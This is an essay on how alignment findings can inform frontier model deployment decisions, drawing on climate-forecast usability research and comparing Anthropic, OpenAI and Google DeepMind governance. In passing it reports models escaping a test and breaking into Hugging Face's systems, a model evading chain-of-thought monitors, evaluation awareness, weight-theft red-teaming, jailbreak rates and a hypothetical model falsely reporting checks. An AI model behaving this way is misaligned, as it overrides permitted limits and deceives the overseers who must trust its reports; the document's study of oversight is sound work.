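# Making alignment research usable for the people deciding on frontier model deployment

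## Safety findings and the decision to deploy a frontier model

Alignment research is the study of whether AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, and of how to make them do so. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Inside each company, a small number of people make the deployment decisions: whether to make a new model available, to whom, and under what safeguards. Researchers produce a great deal of evidence that should inform these decisions, but it is harder to establish how much of it does.

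### From training to general release

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text and other data, which gives it general knowledge and skill, and then trains it further to behave as an assistant with certain standards of conduct. The later training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. People already make safety choices during training. After OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back one large run until 28 August 2026 while it set stricter security requirements for the training environment.

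The next stage is internal use, when a developer uses its own model for research, engineering and other operations, often before any public release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a model named Claude Mythos Preview describes this step in unusual detail. Anthropic's staff could start using earlier models as soon as they seemed ready based on tests during training. With this model, the company kept it out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, the team replayed a week of real internal coding requests under monitoring. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The team compiled its findings into a single recommendation, research leaders reviewed it, and the model went into internal use on 24 February 2026.

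Six weeks later Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos Preview only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive cybersecurity work. It decided not to sell the model to the public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's leaders made this decision at their own discretion. The company's safety framework (a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what must be true before it proceeds) did not require the restriction, as the company states in a footnote.

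When developers approve a frontier model for general release, they usually attach conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic released a later model in two forms with identical weights. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, without those restrictions, went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair credits the new classifiers with making the general release safe. The company kept this arrangement for its November models, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and organisations must apply for the less restricted form. OpenAI staggered its release of Astra by customer. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that a limited set of organisations would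 get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers would follow within days.

Some writers use "deployment decision" only for releases to outsiders. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) start from roughly that definition in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, but note that the most advanced systems often enter internal use first and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on it. This section uses the term for internal use as well, because that stage carries serious risks of its own. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use their strongest models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Companies also often fix problems that critics raise after a public release, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI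 Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use attracts no critics. A researcher with a worrying result at this stage may be able to show it to only a dozen people, and nobody else will notice if they set it aside.

### What alignment researchers find

In the most familiar kind of finding, researchers put a model in a situation and count what it does. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and planted tempting targets around them, so that a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The comparison with a model already in use is far more informative than Astra's rate alone. But someone deciding on a release also needs to know that OpenAI ran these tests without its cyber safeguards, and that it cautions that the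 figures do not describe normal production use.

Other researchers test the safeguards. A safeguard may be a refusal that the developer has trained into the model, a classifier that blocks certain requests, or a monitor that watches the model at work and can stop it. On OpenAI's collection of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so the result has to be read together with evidence about the safeguards behind them. One of these is a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, acknowledges that Astra leaves less incriminating material in this reasoning than Sol did, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's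 monitors when testers instructed it to try.

A third body of work, interpretability, studies the numerical activity inside a model that produces its outputs. Researchers can sometimes use it to detect what the model is representing even when its written reasoning gives no sign of it. Anthropic used such methods on Mythos Preview and found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. This is called evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere. Anthropic thought the rate was low enough, given its other evidence, to trust its overall picture of the model. However, it had not applied the method to earlier models, so nobody could tell whether 29% was an improvement.

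Finally, some research produces a method for changing the model. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to changes throughout training, from the initial data to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview several times after early versions took reckless actions in internal use, and it believes the final version is greatly improved, though not entirely free of the tendency. Unlike the other kinds of results, a remedy gives decision-makers the option to delay deployment, apply it and test the model again.

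People deciding whether to deploy a model also weigh capability findings, which concern what the model could do if misused or left unsupervised. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date by essentially every available measure, but withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. There is no reason to expect that favorable alignment findings will usually settle whether to deploy a model.

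### The documents and the outside testers

Most of this evidence reaches the public in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. System cards are long, with more than 240 pages in the one for Mythos Preview and more than 300 in the one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Developers also publish them at release, after deciding to deploy, so they are more useful as a record of what a company considered than as help in making the decision.

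A risk report is a developer's written argument about how large a given risk is, with the evidence for it. Anthropic's risk reports cover all of its models and are published on their own schedule, and each system card explains whether the new model changes their conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, repeats the August 2026 risk report's judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is now "low". The company had previously rated it "very low", but became less certain after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

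A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in other industries have long relied on safety cases. Ziosi and colleagues found only a few frontier AI developers using them, and only for particular risks. The researchers leave open whether the format suits a technology that changes so fast and has dangers nobody can fully list.

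Developers do most of the testing behind these documents themselves. The rest is done by external evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. They include METR, a research group that studies the risks of autonomous AI, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and that external evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most external evaluators have tested models through an external interface before release, without access to the internal systems on which many of the risks depend.

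### A sound result in a release meeting

Good evidence can fail to help the people deciding on deployment. Suppose a developer plans to decide on Thursday whether to release a new model to every customer, release it only to customers who accept extra monitoring, or hold it back for two weeks of further training. An alignment researcher has ten minutes at the meeting. She has run the model through 2,000 simulated office tasks, and in 7% of them it falsely reported to the user that it had run a check. The experiment is sound, and a colleague who repeated it got nearly the same rate. Her slide gives the rate, the method and one alarming transcript.

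The head of product asks whether 7% means that they should wait. The researcher has not considered what the result means for the release. Someone else asks how the model that customers already use compares, but she has not tested it. She wrote the tasks to tempt the model into cutting corners, so she cannot say whether the rate in ordinary work would be close to 7% or a hundred times lower. Nobody has checked whether the extra monitoring would catch the false reports, or whether two more weeks of training would get rid of them. The group records the finding and releases the model to everyone.

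Nobody at that meeting suppressed anything, and general release may have been the right choice. The problem is that the group would have made the same choice if the figure had been 2% or 15%. A better slide would have helped only a little, because most of the missing answers required more experiments: on the current model, with monitoring switched on, and after some retraining. The researcher could have run at least some of these if she had known the options a month earlier. Scholars of climate adaptation, who have faced the same problem for decades, use the term "usability gap" for the difference between what producers of information think is useful and what its users can apply.

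However, results presented in a form that leaders can act on may still be wrong. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview avoided every fault of the invented meeting. It addressed one choice, ended in one recommendation and reached the people who could act on it. But it missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model. Anthropic later concluded that the review had not tested the model hard enough on long-running tasks, and that the short window had drawn attention to the most blatant failures. To its credit, the company had called the review a coarse check. A tidy recommendation may still lead readers to forget how much was left untested. Ziosi and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of presenting AI risk estimates in a way that helps a decision without hiding their uncertainty.

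Beyond clarity, whether a finding is usable seems to depend largely on contact between researchers and decision-makers well before the deployment meeting, while there is still time to choose a different experiment. But this contact can also compromise the researchers' independence. A researcher who joins the planning a month early learns the options, but also the launch date, which customers are waiting and which results would be awkward. An external evaluator who wants access again next year has a reason to be agreeable. Either may drift towards the company's interests in the questions they ask, the methods they use or the conclusions they draw. This is known as capture, and it can happen without dishonesty. Charnock and colleagues, who want evaluators to have access comparable to that of employees, therefore also want them to keep editorial control of their reports, so that a developer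 can remove sensitive details but not a finding because it is unfavourable.

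## What climate adaptation research found about unused information

Researchers in climate adaptation, the work of preparing for droughts, floods and other effects of the climate, encountered the tension between contact and independence decades ago. Governments had paid for forecasts and projections to help water managers, farmers and emergency planners, but many of those people did not use them even when the science was good. Most of what scholars know about the reasons comes from studies of seasonal forecasts, which give the chances of a wet or dry season a few months ahead. Seasonal forecasts suit this research because users must decide whether to act on them before the season begins.

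### Two systems for forecasting El Niño

El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific Ocean that brings drought to some parts of the world and floods to others. Climate scientists learned to predict it after damaging episodes in the 1980s and early 1990s, and several regions then set up systems to share the predictions. Cash, Borck and Patt (2006) compared two of these systems in *Countering the Loading-Dock Approach to Linking Science and Decision Making*, drawing on fifteen interviews. One system served Hawaii, Guam and other Pacific islands with ties to the United States, and the other served southern Africa. Forecasters in both places could draw on the same advances in understanding El Niño, but people in the Pacific found the forecasts much easier to apply.

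The field took the term "loading-dock approach" from the paper's title. It describes a common habit among scientists, who finish a forecast and leave it, like goods on a loading dock, assuming that whoever needs it will come and collect it. Cash, Borck and Patt identified convening, translation, collaboration and mediation as four jobs that somebody has to do instead. The Pacific system did all four much better than the southern African one.

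Convening means bringing the producers and users of information together. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center, which opened in 1994, did this in the Pacific (ENSO is the climate cycle that includes El Niño). *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes the centre as a partnership of US federal agencies, two universities and local water, farming and emergency agencies, with regular meetings and workshops. Southern Africa had no such body. Forecasters agreed on an outlook at a regional meeting, then it was passed down through national, provincial and local offices. That could take weeks, according to an account of the Zimbabwean case from the publisher Tudor Rose, and by then farmers might have bought their seed and started planting.

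Translation includes explaining jargon, but probability is harder to explain. A forecast that gives a 50% chance of below-normal rain also gives a 50% chance of normal or above-normal rain. In 1997 many Zimbabwean farmers took the seasonal forecast to mean that no rain would come, and they acted on that. The Pacific centre used its meetings to explain how to read a forecast, and users told the modellers what kinds of product would help them.

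In collaboration, users help make the forecast. Island agencies contributed local rainfall and streamflow records, which modellers combined with larger climate models. These forecasts could cover one river's flow, or the difference in rain between two sides of an island. Managers believed them partly because they used the managers' own data and covered places they knew. A farmer in Zimbabwe, by contrast, heard a national forecast and had to guess what it meant for one village in a varied landscape.

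In the 2006 comparison, Pacific users rejected a warning in June because it came too early. A forecaster would have had to talk to them to learn this, since more notice naturally seems better. In southern Africa, users asked for the dates of the rainy season and got no answer. Farmers need to know when the rain will come, as well as how much will fall, to decide what to plant and when. Forecasters may not have been able to give reliable dates at that time. If so, part of the gap was scientific and more meetings would not have closed it, but users still needed someone to tell them that reliable dates weren't available.

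The last of the four jobs, mediation, means handling conflicts between the parties, including suspicions about whose interests the information serves. The Pacific centre had to satisfy both the US agency that funded it and the local managers, who could stop taking part if they found its products worthless. In southern Africa, the nearest candidate for this role was a research institute at Columbia University in New York, which struggled as a foreign organisation. Farmers also had grounds for suspicion, because a drought forecast could seem to serve the bankers who restricted their credit.

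Scholars call a body like the Pacific centre a boundary organisation, because it works between researchers and decision-makers and answers to both. Answering to both groups matters more than the office or the title. In the US Great Plains, Cash and colleagues found two local officials doing much the same work without a special organisation.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Cash and colleagues argue that people use information only if they find it salient, credible and legitimate enough. Salient information bears on a choice the user faces and arrives while the user can still make it. Credible information is technically sound by the user's standards. Legitimate information comes from a process the user considers fair, one that took into account the views and interests of the people affected.

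Users may reject information that falls seriously short on any one of these. For example, governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because its scientists had asked questions that were of little interest to governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change worked hard on credibility, with peer review and careful vetting of participants, but developing countries complained that few of their scientists were involved.

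All three qualities are perceptions, and people may disagree about them. Most users can't check a climate model themselves, so they judge its credibility by who took part and whether those people have been right before. A finding can therefore satisfy its audience on all three qualities and still be false. Because the framework is a theory of why people use information, it can't establish whether they should use a particular finding.

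Raising one quality can also lower another. Plant breeders at international research centres were long wary of involving farmers in their trials because they feared losing the standard conditions that made the experiments credible. They protected their credibility with other scientists, but bred crops that did not suit local conditions, tasted wrong or stored badly. Involving decision-makers makes scientists more likely to ask the right question, but it also makes other people more likely to suspect that politics shaped the answer. Sometimes the qualities rise together, as when local data made the Pacific forecasts more relevant and more believable. Cash and colleagues say they have no formula for the balance.

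Porter and Dessai (2016) warn that climate scientists who respond too strongly to users risk antagonising colleagues, who may think they are pushing the science further than it is ready to go. If scientists respond too weakly, users may be left to make poor decisions. Porter and Dessai therefore ask whether co-production, in which researchers and decision-makers jointly set the questions and produce the answers, is a risk worth taking.

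An arrangement in southwest Nebraska suggests one way to reduce that risk. Farmers there draw on a shrinking aquifer, and they and the state's water managers wanted a model of it. They set the questions, asking what would happen to the water level if the district capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal and university scientists kept control of the research and put it through their own peer review. The manager of the local water district and a county agricultural adviser acted as go-betweens. Some Texas districts had no one in that role. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to regulate pumping, but they lacked a model that would show which rules might work or persuade local people to accept them.

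### From useful to usable

Cash and his co-authors mostly studied institutions. *Narrowing the climate information usability gap* (Lemos, Kirchhoff and Ramprasad, 2012) looks more closely at what happens to a particular piece of information. It reviews the research on climate information and distinguishes useful information, which its producers think could help somebody, from usable information, which a particular user can apply in a decision. Scientists can believe they are meeting a need and still produce something nobody can apply, because they do not know how the user decides. The same forecast may be usable for one water agency but not for its neighbour.

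Lemos and colleagues attribute the difference to fit, interplay and interaction. Fit is how well users think the information matches their needs, including its accuracy and timing. A rainfall forecast, for instance, fits a farmer's decision better when combined with planting and harvest patterns and crop insurance data.

Interplay is how new information fits with the knowledge and routines that users already have. Many US water managers resisted climate forecasts because they feared criticism if they departed from established practice and something went wrong. Australian water managers, who faced severe shortages, instead thought the public would not forgive them for ignoring a known risk to the supply. The two groups had similar jobs but expected to be blamed for different mistakes. Tailoring the information does not necessarily overcome such resistance. In the US southwest, scientists adapted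 climate data to managers' needs and built it into models of the water system, but managers still relied on older routines such as environmental impact statements.

Interaction is the amount and quality of contact between producers and users. Water managers in the Pacific Northwest trusted the results of climate modelling because they had watched it develop over several years. Lemos and colleagues single out interaction because it can change the other two factors. Users may find a use for information that had seemed irrelevant, and producers may learn which routine the information has to fit into.

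But interaction takes staff, money and years of attention. Kathryn Oliver and colleagues, writing about health research, cite these demands as part of a general case against co-production. Users of climate information also far outnumber the scientists available to meet them. Lemos and colleagues suggest several substitutes that need fewer resources, including boundary organisations that serve groups of users with similar needs, and online tools that users can adapt for themselves. They acknowledge that more study is needed of what such tools cost and the conditions under which they work.

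### Testing the theory

Fifteen interviews about two forecasting systems cannot establish that convening and mediation caused the difference between them. The Pacific islands had support from US federal agencies. Many users in southern Africa were subsistence farmers, who might have been unable to get the right seed or a draught animal at planting time even with a perfect forecast. The two regions also differed politically, and El Niño has a stronger and more predictable effect on rainfall in the Pacific. Any of these differences could explain part of the result.

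Patt, one of the three researchers behind the comparison, also ran experiments in Zimbabwe with Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata. They first tested whether farmers could work with probabilities. Nearly 100 subsistence farmers bet on a roulette wheel that was half red and half green. A win on green paid more, so the best strategy was to bet on green every time. In the first five rounds, almost everyone placed some bets on red. In the last five, after practice with a similar game about maize, millet and drought, almost half bet only on green. Much of the apparent inability to understand forecasts seems to have been a lack of practice.

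The team then held short workshops before planting to explain the government's forecast, its uncertainties and what farmers might do in response. They chose the participants at random, according to Janet Raloff in *Science News*. Patt, Suarez and Gwata (2005) presented the results in *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers*. According to Tudor Rose, participatory communication of this kind was the main influence on whether farmers used the forecast. Farmers who used it also had better harvests relative to their own past yields. This is better evidence than a comparison of two regions, but the harvest result is weaker than the result on use because farmers decided for themselves whether to follow the forecast, and those who did may have been more capable or better equipped in other ways.

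Practice did not change everywhere after that. *Accessing seasonal weather forecasts and drought prediction information for rural households* (Grey, 2019) reports a survey of 217 households in another part of Zimbabwe. Most had access to seasonal forecasts, often by radio, but some found them inaccurate and hard to understand. UNDP's *Empowering Farmers with PICSA for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes a programme in the south of the country that combines forecasts with past climate data and farmers' knowledge.

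A larger trial in India makes the case for long-term collaboration less clear. In 2022 researchers randomly divided 250 villages in the state of Telangana into three groups. Households in 100 villages received a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, those in 50 were offered insurance, and those in the other 100 received nothing. The three-sentence forecast reached farmers about 40 days before the rains, while they could still change their plans. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary from a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that farmers who learned the monsoon would come later than they had expected cut the land they cultivated by 22%. Those who learned it would come earlier increased it by 21%. Households with the forecast had somewhat better welfare on average, although floods that year make the profit estimates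 imprecise.

None of these farmers had helped to produce the forecast, but it gave them the kind of information that users in southern Africa had requested and not received, and it came in time. That may be most of what a user needs. However, the researchers already knew that farmers' choices depended on when the monsoon started, and they visited the households. No group in the trial took part in a workshop or helped to design the forecast, so the trial cannot show whether closer collaboration would have added anything.

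The farmers whose expectations already matched the forecast did not change how much land they planted or which crops they grew. A study that measured only changes in behaviour would count them as having ignored the forecast, even though they had no reason to change.

The most informative evidence on co-production itself comes from a funder that changed its rules. The US National Estuarine Research Reserve System pays for research to help coastal managers, and between 1998 and 2014 it required applicants to work more and more closely with those managers. Arnott, Neuenfeldt and Lemos (2020), in *Co-producing science for sustainability*, divided the grants into four periods. They randomly selected 30 final project reports from each period and looked for evidence that somebody had used the results. They separated direct use, such as a state agency revising its technical manual, from indirect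 use, in which research shaped priorities or general awareness.

| Period | What the funder required of applicants | Reports with evidence of use, out of 30 | Reports with direct use, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | Discuss the proposal with a reserve | 2 | 2 |
| 2002–2006 | Provide letters of support from potential users | 5 | 2 |
| 2007–2009 | Collaborate with coastal managers and regulators | 8 | 3 |
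| 2010–2014 | Submit a detailed collaboration plan and name a collaboration specialist as co-leader | 11 | 5 |

The odds of finding evidence of use were about eight times higher in the last period than in the first, though the estimate is very imprecise because there were so few cases (95% confidence interval about 2 to 56). The difference disappears once the analysis accounts for how closely researchers and users worked together, which suggests that contact was the reason. But evidence of use did not rise steadily with contact. Half of the projects with a medium level of contact showed evidence of use, compared with a third of those one level higher and half of those that users led or helped to lead. Direct use rose only from two reports to five.

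There are also reasons to doubt the measure. Grantees wrote the reports for a funder that was increasingly keen to hear about collaboration. They wrote them within about 90 days of finishing, often too soon to know what would come of the work, and in just over half of the reports the team could not tell whether anyone had used it. Only one researcher judged use, while two judged the other features. The team also conducted 40 interviews, some years after the projects ended, and used them to reassess 49 projects. Its assessment of use rose for 15 of these, fell for 17 and stayed the same for 17. Finally, the programme under study paid for the research, and Lemos had helped to develop the theory that the findings supported.

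The interviews provide stronger evidence that the rules changed how researchers worked. One grantee admitted that applicants in the early years could "fake" collaboration and still get money. Another began by trying to give the funder the right answer, found that working with users improved the project, and kept doing it. More than half of the projects in each of the first three periods reported no contact with users, but nearly all reported some in the last period. There is good evidence that a funder can get researchers to talk to users, and suggestive evidence that decision-makers then use more of the research.

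Reviewers of the wider literature are similarly cautious. Jagannathan, Arnott and colleagues (2020), in *Great expectations?*, find that co-produced adaptation research appears to improve the use of knowledge, but that scholars have studied the results of co-production too little. Part of the difficulty is that people apply "co-production" to many different ways of working, which makes it harder to learn which of them help, as Mach, Lemos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Actionable knowledge and the art of engagement*.

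Many organisations set up to serve users still concentrate on their data. *Climate services promise better decisions but mainly focus on better data* (Findlater, Webber and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 27 experts on public-sector climate services, which supply climate information to support decisions. Providers tended to concentrate on products at the expense of the process around them, and to rely on broad assumptions about what users wanted. They assessed their work by estimating the product's economic value and seldom asked whether it had improved anyone's decisions. These experts' accounts do not measure how often users benefited, but they suggest that scientists can accept the criticism of the loading dock and carry on much as before, because their institutions still reward better data.

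### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

Much of this applies directly to alignment research. In the invented release meeting, the researcher's 7% figure was credible but had little salience, because it did not help anyone choose between the three options. Earlier contact would probably have helped her for the same reasons it helped the Pacific forecasters. Interplay also matters, because a developer already has launch routines and a safety framework with set thresholds. A result that corresponds to none of them could easily go unused, as the tailored climate data did in the US southwest.

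Climate scientists cannot meet all the farmers and water managers who might use their work. AI researchers have an easier task in this respect, because only a few people at each frontier developer make deployment decisions. Researchers who have access to these people could stay in close contact with all of them. Time is more likely to be the constraint, since a company may decide within a day whether to use a model internally.

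The case of the Australian water managers is less encouraging. They used climate information because they expected the public to blame them for ignoring it. An AI company may feel similar pressure about a public release, but much less about internal use, which outsiders seldom see. At that stage, the people deciding may worry more about causing an unnecessary delay than about ignoring a warning.

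The comparison is weaker when the decision-maker's interests are considered. A water manager cannot prevent El Niño and can only use a forecast to prepare for it, whereas an AI company creates the hazard its researchers study and can hold the model back, but profits from releasing it. A farmer who ignores a good forecast risks losing their own crop, and so has a strong reason to want unwelcome news, but much of the harm from a reckless deployment would fall on people outside the company. Poor fit is a reasonable first guess when a climate forecast goes unused. A safety finding may also go unused because the company's leaders understood it and preferred to go ahead, and better translation would not help with that.

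For the same reason, use is a less reliable sign of success. Scholars call it symbolic use when people cite research to justify a position they have already taken. Arnott and colleagues looked for this in their 120 reports and found no evidence of it, but grantees were unlikely to report it. Climate research therefore offers little guidance on how common symbolic use is. It is an obvious risk in a company that wants evidence for a launch it has already planned.

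Another difference is the company's control over researchers and data. The Pacific centre answered to its funder and to local managers, but neither controlled access to what it studied. An alignment researcher on a company's staff answers to the company, and an external evaluator needs its permission to get in, even for embedded assessments, which give outsiders access to internal systems and staff. The company also holds the model, the records of its use and most of the test results. By the end of a season, anyone can see whether a rain forecast was right. The Telangana forecasters could check their method against fifty years of monsoons and show that it would have been right about 73% of the time. Alignment researchers have no comparable record for rare and serious failures, and developers replace their models too quickly for one to build up.

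Among the cases that Cash and colleagues studied, the closest precedent for in-house safety research is Canada's Atlantic fisheries. The Department of Fisheries and Oceans regulated them and had close ties to the scientific committee that estimated how many fish were left. Managers usually trust scientists who work so closely with them, but outsiders may trust them less, especially if they think politics drives the organisation. Inshore fishermen criticised the committee on these grounds in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its estimates for the northern cod included catch figures from the offshore fleet, which maintained that the stock was healthy, but the committee had no comparable way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen were seeing. After the stock collapsed, the department opened its assessments to a much wider group, and preliminary interviews suggested that this made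 the results both more credible and more legitimate. In the AI case, the people with the missing evidence could be customers, outside testers or companies such as Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into. Their evidence can inform a deployment decision only if the developer has some way to get it beforehand.

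## Establishing who decides, what they can choose and when

Like the Pacific forecasters, alignment researchers have to find out who needs their evidence and when, and they should do so before they design an experiment. This takes five steps:

1. Name the decision. "Is this model safe?" is too vague, but "Should staff let this model write code unattended from Monday?" will do.
2. Name the person who makes it, and the people whose advice that person takes.
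3. List the options that are open, such as full release, release to vetted customers, extra monitoring or more training.
4. Find out which evidence the company's own rules and the law require.
5. Work out the last date on which a result could change the choice.

The fifth step usually has several answers, because each option has its own deadline. A company can limit a model to trusted customers on the morning of the launch. Building and testing a new classifier takes longer, and retraining the model and repeating the evaluations takes longer still. A result that arrives two days before the launch may come early enough to restrict access but far too late for the retraining that would have fixed the problem.

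The natural place to start is the developer's safety framework, though companies differ a good deal in how much they reveal there.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff specialists draft a risk report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The two executives then judge whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and deploying models. After approving the report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors.

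The board and the trust need to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose so much. In other cases, the policy doesn't specify whether either body can overrule the two executives, although a board generally has power over its chief executive. The directors will normally hear only after the decision, so a researcher with bad news about a model should take it to the executives or to the specialists who draft the report.

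The policy is less helpful on internal use. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but readers could not have used the policy to identify the research leaders who reviewed Mythos Preview before its internal use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a separate section on the review before internal use, so the two documents are worth reading together.

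The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may be using the model throughout that period. The next risk report must discuss whether the deployment decision still seems reasonable. This review is useful, but it comes too late to inform the original decision.

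Outside review has a similar problem. Anthropic must obtain it only when a risk report covers a model above a certain capability threshold and the public version omits important information, or when the trust asks for it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The board normally sees a report after executives have approved it, so a compulsory review will usually finish too late for the decision it examines. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and hopes eventually to complete reviews before the board and the trust consider a report.

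The options have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The company dropped that general commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations involving highly capable models. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

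One odd consequence is that a finding about another company's safeguards could determine whether Anthropic is bound to delay. Another is that most findings about Anthropic's own models no longer trigger anything automatically and have an effect only if two people find them persuasive. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of the rewrite, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that little in the new policy was likely to constrain the company and that its central principle was trust. He thought the most important parts were the regular risk reports, the published safety goals and the points at which particular people can veto a big advance in capability.

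### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

According to OpenAI's account of its safety practices, its Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what a model can do and makes a recommendation before deployment, company leaders decide, and the board oversees them. The group draws its members from across the company. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, assigns the go or no-go decision, and the acceptance of any remaining risk, to the chief executive or a designee. That person can reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse the decision. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI also gave the board's safety committee authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

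The 2025 framework has two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the "High" level need adequate safeguards before deployment, and those at the "Critical" level also need them during development. A finding that moves a model between these levels can therefore affect a training run, which a researcher thinking only about the launch might overlook.

OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that results from outside testers inform its model reviews. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. Neither statement commits OpenAI to wait for a tester's results or act on them.

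The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built around "critical capability levels", with early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. After a warning, staff assess how close the model is and draw up a response plan. If a model has reached a critical level, a corporate governance body must find the company's safety case adequate before release. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework does not name an individual who decides, so a researcher would have to ask someone at the company who that is.

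| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Staff specialists, through a draft risk report | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the response plan or safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person | A corporate governance body, with no named individual |
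| Who can overrule | Board and trust must approve if marginal risk is central; otherwise silent | Board | Silent |
| Outside input required | Review of some heavily redacted reports, or when the trust asks | None in every case; outside tests where OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | None in every case; outside experts as needed |
| If a risk can be neither shown nor ruled out | The two executives use their judgement; no default | The advisory group can ask for more research | Early warning leads to closer assessment; no default |

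Companies revise these procedures often, so anyone planning work around one should check the current version and confirm with staff that people follow it.

### When the evidence settles nothing

The last row of the table matters most for alignment research, which rarely proves that a dangerous tendency is present or absent. Anthropic's experience with one threshold shows how a company may act while that question is unresolved.

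The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company whose models help improve the next models might advance faster than anyone can test the results. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This seems sensible when taking a precaution takes less effort than determining whether it is necessary.

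The company then had trouble defining the threshold itself. Under the July 2026 policy, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects the rate of progress to double, and automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. In a year at double the rate, the gain would be about 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because that does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

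Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. The policy's threshold is similar, but it covers capabilities as a whole and uses as its baseline the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without much AI assistance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

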